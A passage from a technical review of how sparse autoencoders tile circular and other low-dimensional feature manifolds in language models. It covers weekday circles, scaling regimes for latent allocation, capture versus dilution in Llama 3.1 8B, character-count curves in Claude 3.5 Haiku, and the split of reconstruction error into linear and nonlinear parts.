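Dorrell also shows that another latent cannot lower the loss once the length of every point's residual is at most half the penalty weight, which is 0.05 for a weight of 0.1. A latent that points straight at an activation leaves a residual of exactly 0.05, because (1 − z)² + 0.1z is smallest at z = 0.95, so the penalty makes the reconstruction slightly too short. Splitting therefore stops when each of seven points has its own latent. On a continuous circle with N latents, a point with two active latents has a residual of 0.05/cos(π/N), which is 0.071 for 4 latents and 0.0504 for 24. This is always above 0.05, so in theory the splitting never ends, although each new latent helps less than the last.

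If the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found were continuous, larger dictionaries should keep splitting it into more latents. The seven weekday states that Gupta and colleagues describe in Llama 3.1 8B should need only about seven, although the spread within each cluster could lead to more. A small dictionary can't distinguish these cases, because seven latents could also cover seven arcs of a continuous circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that each latent in trained autoencoders responds to a limited region of the weekday shape.

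### Autoencoders trained on a circle

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents and an L1 penalty on points from a single circle. With more latents, the decoder directions spread around the circle and each latent was active on a shorter arc, a pattern they call tiling. The loss fell slightly with each increase, and it could take dozens of latents to level off.

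These autoencoders had nothing else to represent. In a real one, a latent used for the weekday circle is unavailable for other features, many of which may still lack one. In the Anthropic update that discussed multi-dimensional features, Chris Olah gave an example from an autoencoder that had found 13 million features. It had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about individual coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remain to be found, most of them very rare.

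Michaud and colleagues asked whether tiling common features with many latents could keep an autoencoder from ever learning rare ones. A common feature appears in so many activations that adding another latent to represent it slightly better may lower the total loss more than adding the first latent for a rare feature.

### Dividing latents among features

To study the trade-off, Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of allocation. Feature i is present in a share pᵢ of the activations, and the autoencoder gives it nᵢ latents. Let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the average loss on that feature when it is present, including both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Training then amounts to minimising

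p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

subject to n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N.

The losses add up in this way only if each latent serves a single feature and the features lie in perpendicular subspaces. Neither condition holds exactly. For example, the features for months, seasons and holidays probably overlap. Autoencoders also show feature absorption, in which a latent for words that start with S stays inactive on "short" because a latent for "short" represents that information instead. Michaud and colleagues assume both conditions as simplifications to make the problem manageable.

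One latent is enough to represent a feature that is simply present or absent, so a second adds nothing. If all features were like this, an autoencoder with N latents would do best to use one for each of the N most common features, and a larger autoencoder would find proportionally more features.

Features that can be tiled have a loss that falls gradually. Michaud and colleagues describe the two sides of the trade-off with power laws:

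pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

L(n) ∝ n^−β

The features are ranked from most to least common, so a large α means that frequency falls steeply with rank. A large β means that the loss on a feature falls quickly with the first few latents, so adding more reduces it only slightly.

This model comes from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which uses it to explain why the error of neural networks falls as a power law as they get larger. There, a network divides its capacity among many separate data manifolds, and the error on each falls as n^(−c/D), where D is the manifold's number of dimensions. The value of c depends on how the network approximates functions, and is at least 2 for piecewise constant approximations and at least 4 for piecewise linear ones.

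### When common features take most of the latents

At the best allocation, moving one latent from any feature to another cannot help, so the last latent on each feature must bring the same gain. If all features follow the same loss curve, that gain is proportional to pᵢ · nᵢ^−(1+β). Setting it equal for all features gives

nᵢ = κ · i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

where κ is the number of latents on the most common feature. The allocation falls below one latent at about rank D, where κ · D^−γ = 1. Features beyond this rank get none, so D is the number of features the autoencoder finds. All the latents together must add up to N:

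N ≈ κ · (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ)

If β is greater than α, then γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets keeps growing, roughly as D^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). Since κ = D^γ, this gives D ≈ (1 − γ)N. A fixed share of the latents therefore goes to new features, however large the autoencoder becomes. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 2, the autoencoder finds about half as many features as it has latents.

If β is less than α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. The number of latents on the most common feature then grows in proportion to N, and

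D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

The exponent is below 1, so the share of latents that represent a new feature shrinks towards zero as the autoencoder grows. Michaud and colleagues call this the pathological regime. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an autoencoder with 100 times as many latents learns only about 25 times as many features.

The total loss also follows a power law in both regimes, falling as N^−α in the first and as N^−β in the second, so a smooth improvement with size does not show which regime an autoencoder is in.

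One manifold can be enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed exactly one latent. When β was far below α, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

A short calculation shows where such a number comes from. Take the frequency of the most common feature as 1 and suppose β = 0.05. With nearly 100 million latents on the manifold, the last one lowers the loss by about

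0.05 × (10⁸)^−1.05 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

Adding a first latent for the feature at rank D lowers the loss by D^−1.5. At D ≈ 2.9 million, this equals the reduction from the smallest refinement of the manifold. Beyond that rank, even the smallest refinement lowers the loss more than a first latent for a new feature does.

### What this means for a single circle

The earlier calculations suggest that an ordinary circle does not cause this problem. Its excess loss shrinks as 1/N², which corresponds to β = 2. In Brill's terms, a circle has D = 1, and tiling it with one latent per stretch has c = 2. Repeating the calculation above with β = 2 puts only about 13,000 of the 100 million latents on the manifold, even though it is the most common feature in the data. Weekdays would get far fewer because they are much rarer. This fits the trained autoencoders, whose loss levelled off after dozens of latents.

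On a manifold with D dimensions, n latents are typically spaced a distance proportional to n^(−1/D) apart. The excess loss is proportional to the square of that distance, so β is about 2/D. By this estimate, β is below 0.5 only when D is greater than 4. A helix for numbers is a one-dimensional curve no matter how many Fourier features it combines, so it should behave more like the circle once the latents are close enough together to follow its shortest period.

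Michaud and colleagues found the same dependence on dimension when they trained autoencoders on hyperspheres, which are higher-dimensional versions of a circle or sphere. For some of the larger hyperspheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For hyperspheres of dimension 6 to 8, they measured β at roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents.

That is well below the roughly 0.3 that the simple estimate predicts, possibly because the measured loss includes the sparsity penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the loss on a point at distance 1 cannot fall below 0.0975. Including this floor makes the loss curve look flatter than a curve of only the loss that tiling can still remove. The floor also means that the power law must end somewhere, but the simulation extends it to almost 100 million latents, about 10,000 times as many as the measurements cover.

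### When the radius varies

All of these circles and hyperspheres are hollow, with every point at the same distance from the centre. The weekday shape in GPT-2 is more like a cone, with a radius that grows with intensity, so Michaud and colleagues also trained autoencoders on points whose distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2. The tiling disappeared, and the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle, with both ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders. They consider this result probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause pathological scaling in practice.

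The four latents probably point in opposite pairs along two perpendicular axes. A point at radius r and angle θ from one of these directions then activates that latent with strength r cos θ and a neighbouring one with strength r sin θ. A ReLU encoder can compute these strengths exactly at every radius, with no threshold.

A latent needs a threshold to cover only a narrow arc of the circle, but a fixed threshold works poorly when the radius varies. For a point at radius r and angle θ from the latent's direction, the latent is active when r cos θ exceeds a threshold t. With 24 latents, setting t = 0.97 limits each one to 15 degrees on either side of its direction when r = 1. At r = 0.9, no latent is active, and at r = 2, each is active up to 61 degrees away, so eight or nine are active at every point. Lowering the threshold enough for points at r = 0.5 to activate a latent would make each latent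 active over about 60 degrees on either side even at r = 1.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes this limitation in general terms. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the latents with the highest scores, so it can separate concepts by angle. If its encoder has no offsets, doubling the radius doubles every score, and the same latents are selected. The plateau that Michaud and colleagues found might therefore not appear in TopK autoencoders, which they did not test on these shapes.

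The plateau also seems to come from the encoder rather than the loss. In Dorrell's idealised dictionary, all points on a ray can share one latent, whatever their distance from the offset. If the radius doubles, the strengths needed to rebuild the point also double, and finer tiling still reduces them by the same proportion. A better encoder could therefore restore the tiling.

It is less certain that the plateau applies to the weekday cone itself. In the experiment, intensity and angle shared the same plane, whereas in the cone, intensity also has a direction of its own. Call that direction u, and let e₁ and e₂ span the plane of the circle, as in the earlier model of a cone. If a latent at angle φ reads an activation with intensity s and angle θ along cos(φ)e₁ + sin(φ)e₂ − tu, its score is

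s(cos(θ − φ) − t)

Changing s changes the size of this score but never its sign, so the latent is active on the same arc at every intensity. The value of t determines how narrow the arc can be. A ReLU encoder can tile a cone this way because subtracting a multiple of u makes the threshold rise and fall with the intensity. Michaud and colleagues did not train autoencoders on a cone, so it is unknown whether training would produce this solution.

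They also did not test manifolds with ripples like those in the weekday and month circles. Ripples spread a one-dimensional curve over more dimensions, so two neighbouring latents can no longer exactly reconstruct every point between them. This should make additional latents more useful, at least until they are close enough together to follow the ripples.

### Estimates from real autoencoders

Judging whether real autoencoders are in the pathological regime requires knowing α and β for a real model's features. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate α from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents by how often they are active and measured how quickly that frequency falls between ranks 100 and 10,000. On logarithmic axes, the slope was −0.74 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about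 32,000. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent corresponds to one feature.

This reading appears inconsistent with their own definition. If frequency falls as i^−(1+α), a slope of −0.57 means that α is −0.43. The pathological regime requires α to be greater than β, which is positive, so the measured slopes would be evidence against that regime. But they are weak evidence either way, because the frequencies of latents may differ considerably from those of the features. Tiling splits one common feature into many latents that are each active less often, and absorption also changes how often latents are active.

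Their second estimate, which they call highly speculative, comes from the scaling laws of language models. If a model improves by learning features in order of frequency, we should be able to infer α from how quickly its loss falls with size. Published exponents would put α between 0.07 and 0.34, above the β of 0.05 measured on hyperspheres but far below the 2 expected for a circle.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for direct signs of tiling. If many latents tile one low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring latents should have nearly identical decoder directions. They computed the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's in Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were well above those expected for random directions, but few were close to 1.

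Some of the autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one autoencoder with about 262,000 latents. The nearest neighbour of each was dead, meaning it was never active in over 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not dividing a manifold between them. Many of the active latents in these pairs responded to single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the autoencoder had begun to tile some underlying shape during training, until the penalty on active latents left one of each pair dead.

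The result makes it unlikely that thousands of latents lie on a circle, but the check would miss moderate tiling. On a flat circle, 12 evenly spaced latents give neighbouring directions a similarity of 0.87, and exceeding 0.97 takes 26. The check is also least sensitive to the manifolds that would absorb the most latents. If 10,000 directions were scattered at random over a hypersphere in eight dimensions, the similarity between nearest neighbours would typically be about 0.94, and reaching 0.97 would take roughly 100,000 directions.

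The result was different for the image model Inception-v1, where a substantial fraction of the latents in a 7,680-latent autoencoder had a neighbour with almost the same direction. This could be tiling or simple duplication. The L1 penalty barely discourages duplicates, because splitting one latent's activation between two identical latents leaves the total unchanged.

Michaud and colleagues do not determine whether the autoencoders used on language models are in the pathological regime, because they know neither the true frequencies of the features nor the shapes of the manifolds.

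## What trained autoencoders do with weekdays, years and counts

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues counted the latents that trained autoencoders use for nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B whose shapes were already known, including weekdays and years. The autoencoders used many more latents for a concept than the number of dimensions its shape needs, and several latents often covered the same part of the shape.

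### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent a shape, based on which latents are active as the activation moves along the shape.

- **Capture:** one small group of latents rebuilds every point, and only their strengths change. The group has at most as many latents as the shape's subspace has dimensions, which is two for a flat circle and three for a simple helix.
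- **Shattering:** each latent is active in its own region, and different regions share almost no latents. For weekdays, seven latents could each be active on a single day.
- **Dilution:** several latents are active at each point, and the set changes gradually. Five latents might be active on Monday, and four of those plus a new one on Tuesday. No small group can rebuild the whole shape.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Reconstruction error can be low in all three cases, so it cannot be used to tell which one an autoencoder has learned.

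### The conditions for capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows if three conditions hold. Suppose the shape lies in a flat subspace with k dimensions.

1. The dictionary contains k latents whose directions exactly span that subspace.
2. The cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary is between −μ and μ, where μ < 1/(2k − 1).
3. The autoencoder's reconstruction error on the shape is at most λ.

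Those k latents alone can then reconstruct every point on the shape with an error of at most a constant times λ. The limit on similarity between latents is 1/3 for a flat circle and about 0.07 for the eight-dimensional number helix in GPT-J. It applies to every pair in the dictionary, so a single pair of near-duplicates, like those in Gemma Scope, is enough to exceed it.

The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that picks directions one at a time and can give them negative strengths. A real autoencoder can only give directions positive strengths, so it needs at least three latents for a circle centred on the learned offset. If the three are evenly spaced, the cosine similarity between any two is −0.5, which is outside the limit.

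A ring on a cone is easier to capture. If the component that all the days share is at least 1.41 times as long as the ring's radius, three perpendicular latents can reconstruct every day with positive strengths. An autoencoder can therefore capture a shape like the weekday ring, but the theorem does not establish whether training leads it to do so.

### A test with 48 known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first looked for the three regimes in artificial data. They built 48 shapes: six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They scaled them to the same average size and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of random points on four shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million points and varied the number of active latents from 3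 to 25.

They measure capture with restricted R². They pick the latent whose direction explains the most variance in a shape's contribution, remove what it explains, and repeat on what is left. After n picks, they rebuild the shape from those n latents alone and calculate the share of its variance that the reconstruction explains. If n equals the number of dimensions and the score is near 1, the autoencoder has captured the shape.

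The score was highest with about four active latents. When more were active, many of them were redundant at each point. With three, the only smaller number the researchers tried, latents were shared among several unrelated shapes.

The position of this peak is surprising. The formulas for the shapes imply that four of them together span 10 or 11 dimensions on average, so four active latents cannot supply a full set of coordinates for each shape. When the researchers later grouped latents by which were active together, the groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active latents, which fits the 10 or 11 dimensions better.

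The test is also easier than working with a language model in one respect. All 48 shapes together need about 126 dimensions, so they just fit into the 128 available and hardly require superposition.

### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

For the main study, Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders on residual stream activations at layer 19 from 500 million tokens. They used the standard design with an L1 penalty, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. Matryoshka autoencoders divide the dictionary into nested groups, and the smaller groups are also trained to reconstruct activations on their own.

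The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the number of entries in the activation. For all designs except the standard one, the target was 64, 128 or 256 active latents. The researchers analysed only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance (FVU below 0.15). Of the 25 autoencoders they list for these designs, 16 met this threshold.

They then recorded the activation at the last token of prompts that varied one concept. The weekday set had 420 prompts that gave a time and a day, and the year set had 199 prompts that gave a date. The other concepts included colour, temperature, age and geographical location.

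Restricted R² rose as they added latents, and levelled off only when there were many more latents than the shape has dimensions. They do not say how many latents this took. In their general description of dilution, the group of latents is often about ten times as large as the number of dimensions, which would mean 20 or 30 latents for the weekday ring. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute these shapes.

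That conclusion rests on an average over concepts and autoencoders, so it may not hold for weekdays. The weekday prompts combined each day with about 60 different times, and Gupta and colleagues found that Llama stores the time at the day's token almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. If the score includes this variation, the autoencoder needs extra latents for the time, even if three are enough for the day. The researchers could exclude everything but the shape itself in the artificial data, where they knew each shape's exact contribution, but they could not do this in Llama.

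### Latents for single days

Bhalla and colleagues mapped where each weekday latent is active by sampling points in the space of the top three principal components of the weekday activations. They ran the points through each autoencoder and coloured each point by its most active latent. Each day had a separate region. The regions were angular sectors in TopK autoencoders and had flat boundaries in the standard ones, as the theory of Hindupur and colleagues predicts.

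Some latent is always the most active, so a map like this would have regions even if three latents had captured the ring. The match between the regions and the days is stronger evidence for tiling.

*Calendar feature geometry in GPT 2 layer 8 residual stream* compares GPT-2 autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents. The smallest has one weekday latent, which is active on all seven days. The largest is 128 times the size but has only ten weekday latents. Seven of them are active on one day each, and three are active on every day.

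This count is close to what an autoencoder should produce if the weekdays are seven separate points, and far below the 20 or 30 latents that heavy dilution would imply. But the two counts are not directly comparable, because the GPT-2 analysis included only latents that responded strongly to weekday names, while selection by restricted R² can also include latents that contribute to the reconstruction for other reasons.

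### Latents for years

GPT-2's autoencoders divide years less neatly than weekdays. Only the largest have more than a few latents for single years. Most year latents are active on a range of years, or on a pattern such as the beginning and end of decades. PCA arranged the directions in calendar order along an arc when the analysis included these broader latents, but with single-year latents alone it separated only a few years of the twenty-first century.

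In Llama, most of the autoencoders have latents that are active every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. The year 1943, for example, might activate one latent for years that end in 3 and another for the 1940s. Ten latents for final digits and twenty for decades could cover 200 years, which would take 200 latents at one per year. The ten-year latents resemble the periodic code for numbers. A latent for years ending in 3 covers a single stretch of a circle with period 10, even though its active years are a decade apart.

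The tokenizer may explain part of the pattern. Llama 3.1 splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1943 becomes "194" and then "3". Bhalla and colleagues recorded the last token, so a latent that is active every ten years may mainly respond to the token "3". The decade latents are more informative, because the model must have moved information about the decade over from the previous token.

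### Grouping latents by when they are active

An interpreter who wants to see a whole shape has to find out which of the tens of thousands of latents belong to it. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets and which neuroscientists have used to study groups of neurons. The model ignores how strong each latent is and records only whether it is active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1). The probability of a whole pattern is proportional to

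exp( Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ )

where the second sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ adjusts for how common latent i is, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between latents i and j. If the state of every other latent stays the same, the odds that j is active are e^(4J) times as high when i is active as when it is not. A coupling of 0.5 raises the odds by a factor of 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 lowers them by the same factor.

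Because the other latents stay fixed, the couplings can separate direct links from indirect ones. Latents for "Monday" and "meeting" might often be active together because both words appear in texts about office work. If a third latent for office work fully explains this, the coupling between the first two is zero.

The couplings are positive in the capture regime, because the whole group is active at every point. They are negative under shattering, because a latent for Monday is inactive when the one for Tuesday is active. Dilution produces both positive and negative couplings.

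To find groups, the researchers fit the couplings to predict each latent's state from all the others, with a penalty that removes weak couplings. They look for communities of latents with large couplings of either sign, so seven latents for the days of the week can form a group even if they are never active together. They then use PCA to check that the strengths of the latents in each group lie close to a low-dimensional space.

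Mutual exclusion is hard to detect when latents are rarely active. Suppose the latents for Monday and Tuesday are each active on one token in 2,000. If they were independent, they would both be active on only one token in four million on average, so a sample of a million tokens could not show that they exclude each other.

In a small test, Bhalla and colleagues checked whether the couplings and four other measures grouped nine latents by concept, using the top three each for weekdays, colours and temperature. The couplings grouped them clearly, and so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active when another is. The cosine similarity of the decoder directions and the correlation between the latents' strengths did not group them by concept.

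They then applied the Ising method to the latents of one BatchTopK autoencoder without specifying which concepts to look for. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a group they had not known about, for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They do not list weekdays among them. They describe the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the boundaries between groups.

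Another option is to build the groups into training. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a network that switches whole blocks of directions on or off together. On artificial shapes, a single block recovered a shape better than the same number of latents chosen from a standard autoencoder. They applied the method to image models, and it is not yet known whether it would assign the weekday ring in a language model to one block.

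### Why similar directions were enough in GPT-2

Engels and colleagues had found the weekday, month and year circles in GPT-2 by clustering latents on cosine similarity, the measure that failed in Llama. The two results are compatible because Engels and colleagues looked for any recognisable shapes and could not know how many they had missed, while Bhalla and colleagues started from known concepts and tested whether the measure sorted the latents for those concepts correctly.

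The number of latents also affects whether clustering finds the group. If every day has a latent, a clustering method can link each day to the next. With only three latents, some of these links may be missing. For example, latents for Monday, Wednesday and Friday would have pairwise similarities of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.05 in the simple cone model, which are too low to clearly suggest a group.

The procedure for restricted R² removes what each chosen latent explains before it picks the next, so it favours directions that differ from those already chosen. If Bhalla and colleagues selected the nine latents this way, they made the test even harder for cosine similarity.

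Even in GPT-2, finding clusters of calendar latents depends on the clustering method. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT 2 layer 8 residual stream* compressed the decoder directions to two dimensions and then looked for dense clusters. It found a cluster of single-year latents, but none for weekdays or months.

To plot a known group of latents, Engels and colleagues added up the latents' contributions. Bhalla and colleagues instead projected the original activations onto the subspace that the group's directions span. This gave a more faithful picture of the weekday and colour shapes, since it avoids the distortions that come from the latents' thresholds.

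### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Tiling also occurs for a quantity that is not periodic. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, although its input does not include the length of each token.

The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers with one dictionary. Among its 10 million latents, they found ten that respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, and two or three latents are usually active at once.

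They also averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three principal components, and six components capture 95% of the variance between them. The ten latents reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. The latents tile the curve, since different latents cover different stretches, but there are only ten of them for a six-dimensional subspace.

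Haiku uses this six-dimensional subspace to predict line breaks. When the researchers replaced the average for the true count with the average for a different count, only within this subspace, they changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The model stores the count along a curve that bends through six dimensions, even though a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. To tell 150 counts apart on a single line, the model would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbours. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct and all counts at a similar distance from the origin. It also has ripples, for the same reason as the month circle.

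The model stores the current character count on a curve, and stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. An attention head compares the two. Its weights shift one curve along the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest when only a few characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If both numbers were stored along a single direction, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising without a peak.

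Described in terms of latents, the same step is a long list of weights between every count latent and every width latent. The list is accurate, but it makes the shift hard to see. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

Several heads apply different shifts. One head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but the sum of the heads' outputs separates the two cases. The model later represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from those that don't.

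The researchers still needed the latents to find the curve. They had started with probes but made little progress, partly because they did not know which quantities the model stored or at which tokens. They also found that dictionaries of different sizes divide the counts into similar ranges, although some latents split by line width. They take this as a sign that the scaling problem raised by Michaud and colleagues does not arise for this curve.

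T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study with open models, using text with 150-character lines. In public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, it found latents that peak at particular counts, such as one near 62 in Llama and one near 69 in Gemma. The directions of the selected latents span nearly the whole curve in both models. This test is weaker than reconstruction because it doesn't check whether the latents have the right strengths. The match was worse in GPT-2, which also predicted line breaks poorly.

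### Reading a latent labelled "Monday"

Interpreters usually label a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly, which can hide the latent's role in a larger shape. T-Tech found that automatic descriptions of the counting latents often missed their connection to position. In the temperature curve from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one latent is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the two latents lie at opposite ends of one scale.

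A strongly active latent labelled "Monday" is good evidence that a token refers to Monday. The label does not show that Monday is next to Tuesday and far from Thursday, because that information is in the arrangement of the whole group of latents. Monday may still be present when the latent is inactive, since another latent can cover the same region. Weak activity is ambiguous because the activation may lie towards the edge of the latent's region, or the text may be less definite about the day.

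Two autoencoders may divide the week differently. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their autoencoders, the decoder directions matched only weakly. How strongly the latents fired matched much better when they compared only activations from one concept. The arrangement of the days is therefore more reproducible than any particular "Monday" latent.

The label is also an unreliable guide to steering. On a circle of radius 1, adding Monday's direction to the activation for Tuesday produces a point 1.80 from the centre, in the direction halfway between the two days. To reach Monday, the experimenter also has to remove the contributions of the latents that represent Tuesday.

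## How much reconstruction error periodic features can explain

Every sparse autoencoder leaves part of the activations unexplained, and a circle that it misses or represents coarsely adds to this error. Periodic features probably account for a few percent of the error at most, because days, months and numbers make up a small fraction of ordinary text. No published study appears to have measured this share directly, so any estimate has to combine measurements of the total error with the geometry of a circle.

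### Linear and nonlinear error

Larger autoencoders reconstruct activations better, but their error levels off above zero. Researchers call this remaining error "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues examined it in 329 public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and skipped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations.

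For each autoencoder, they calculated the error e = x − x̂ and searched for a matrix B that predicts it from the activation:

e ≈ Bx

The linear part of the reconstruction error e is Bx, where B is a linear map fitted to predict e from the activation x. The nonlinear part is the remainder, e − Bx. B was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on the other 97,000. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder.

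A matrix can do this well if the autoencoder ignores whole directions in the activation, because the error along such a direction is the activation's own component, which B can copy. Shortening may also contribute, since Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but it is not the main explanation. If it were, the cosine similarity between Bx and x would be close to 1, and it was only about 0.5.

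Engels and colleagues also measured the share of the activations' variance that neither the autoencoder nor the matrix captures, which they call the nonlinear FVU. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, with the number of active latents held fixed. Nearly all the improvement from a larger dictionary in these layers therefore came from a drop in the linear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear FVU also fell somewhat as the dictionary grew. Allowing more active latents reduced it too.

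### What the two parts contain

To explain the split, Engels and colleagues divide the error into three terms:

e = absent features + introduced error + dense component

Absent features have no latent in the dictionary. Introduced error comes from the autoencoder's mistakes on features it does represent. The dense component is anything in the activation that does not lie in a low-dimensional subspace, such as Gaussian noise. They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

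They checked this on artificial activations with known contents. They used an autoencoder's reconstructions as the new activations, deleted some latents to imitate absent features, and added noise to imitate the dense component and the introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the introduced error. The method did not work on sums of random vectors, so it relies on some property of the directions that real autoencoders learn.

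They then took one Gemma 2 9B autoencoder, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn. But the gap is modest, and the new autoencoder still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error. Both kinds of error also worsened the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

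The study did not look for periodic features. Its dense component excludes circles by definition, because a circle lies in a plane. A circle that the autoencoder misses would count as an absent feature, and an imperfectly represented one would add to the introduced error.

Another of their tests, which uses a linear probe to predict the squared length of the error, could easily overlook circles. The probe explained 70 to 95% of the variance in that length for nearly all the autoencoders. It did worse on the nonlinear part of the error alone, which they take as a sign that this part is not a sparse sum of one-dimensional features. However, the probe would also do badly on a ring centred on the origin. Every weekday adds the same squared length, but any weighted sum of the ring's two coordinates averages zero over the week, so a linear probe can't use it to detect that a weekday is present.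 The probe would do better on a cone, because all the days share a direction.

### A circle on its own

For a single circle, we can work out the linear and nonlinear parts of the error exactly. Suppose the activations x are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. If the autoencoder has no latents for the circle, it returns the centre, and the error is x itself. The identity matrix predicts this error from x perfectly, so all the error is linear.

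Now suppose that N evenly spaced latents tile the circle, with N at least 3, and only the nearest one is active. If its direction d is at an angle φ to x, the error is

e = x − cos φ · d

Its squared length is 1 − cos²φ, and the tiling formula gives the average, m.

We next need the best matrix B. Rotating the circle by the gap between two latents changes nothing, and neither does reflecting it across one of them. The best prediction must have the same symmetry, which leaves only a multiple of the activation, Bx = ax. Least squares gives

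a = average of e·x = average of (1 − cos²φ) = m

The linear error is therefore mx, with an average squared length of m². Dividing by the total error, m, gives a linear share of m²/m = m. A better tiling has a smaller m, so a matrix can predict a smaller fraction of its error.

| Latents on the circle | Total error | Linear part | Nonlinear part | Linear share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
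| 3 | 0.293 | 0.086 | 0.207 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.033 | 0.149 | 18% |
| 7 | 0.064 | 0.004 | 0.060 | 6% |
| 12 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 2% |

When an autoencoder first tiles a circle, the total error falls sharply, but the nonlinear part rises from zero to about 0.2. With more latents, the nonlinear part also shrinks. If coarsely tiled circles supplied most of the nonlinear error in Gemma, we would expect larger dictionaries to reduce it by tiling those circles more finely. But nonlinear error in the middle layers stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew. Either circles contribute little of it, or larger dictionaries also start to tile new circles, which adds about as much nonlinear error as the finer tiling removes.

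The result depends on having one active latent per point. A second active latent can remove the error completely, which fits the finding that nonlinear error falls when more latents may be active. Under an L1 penalty, however, two active latents still leave the reconstruction slightly too short. Between two neighbouring latents, the error is then almost everywhere a fixed vector that points halfway between them, and its linear share is

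(sin(π/N) / (π/N))²

For seven latents this is 93%, compared with 6% in the table. The calculation with one active latent is more relevant to Gemma Scope, whose JumpReLU autoencoders have no L1 penalty. Neither result applies if the weekdays are seven separate points, because seven latents can reconstruct those exactly.

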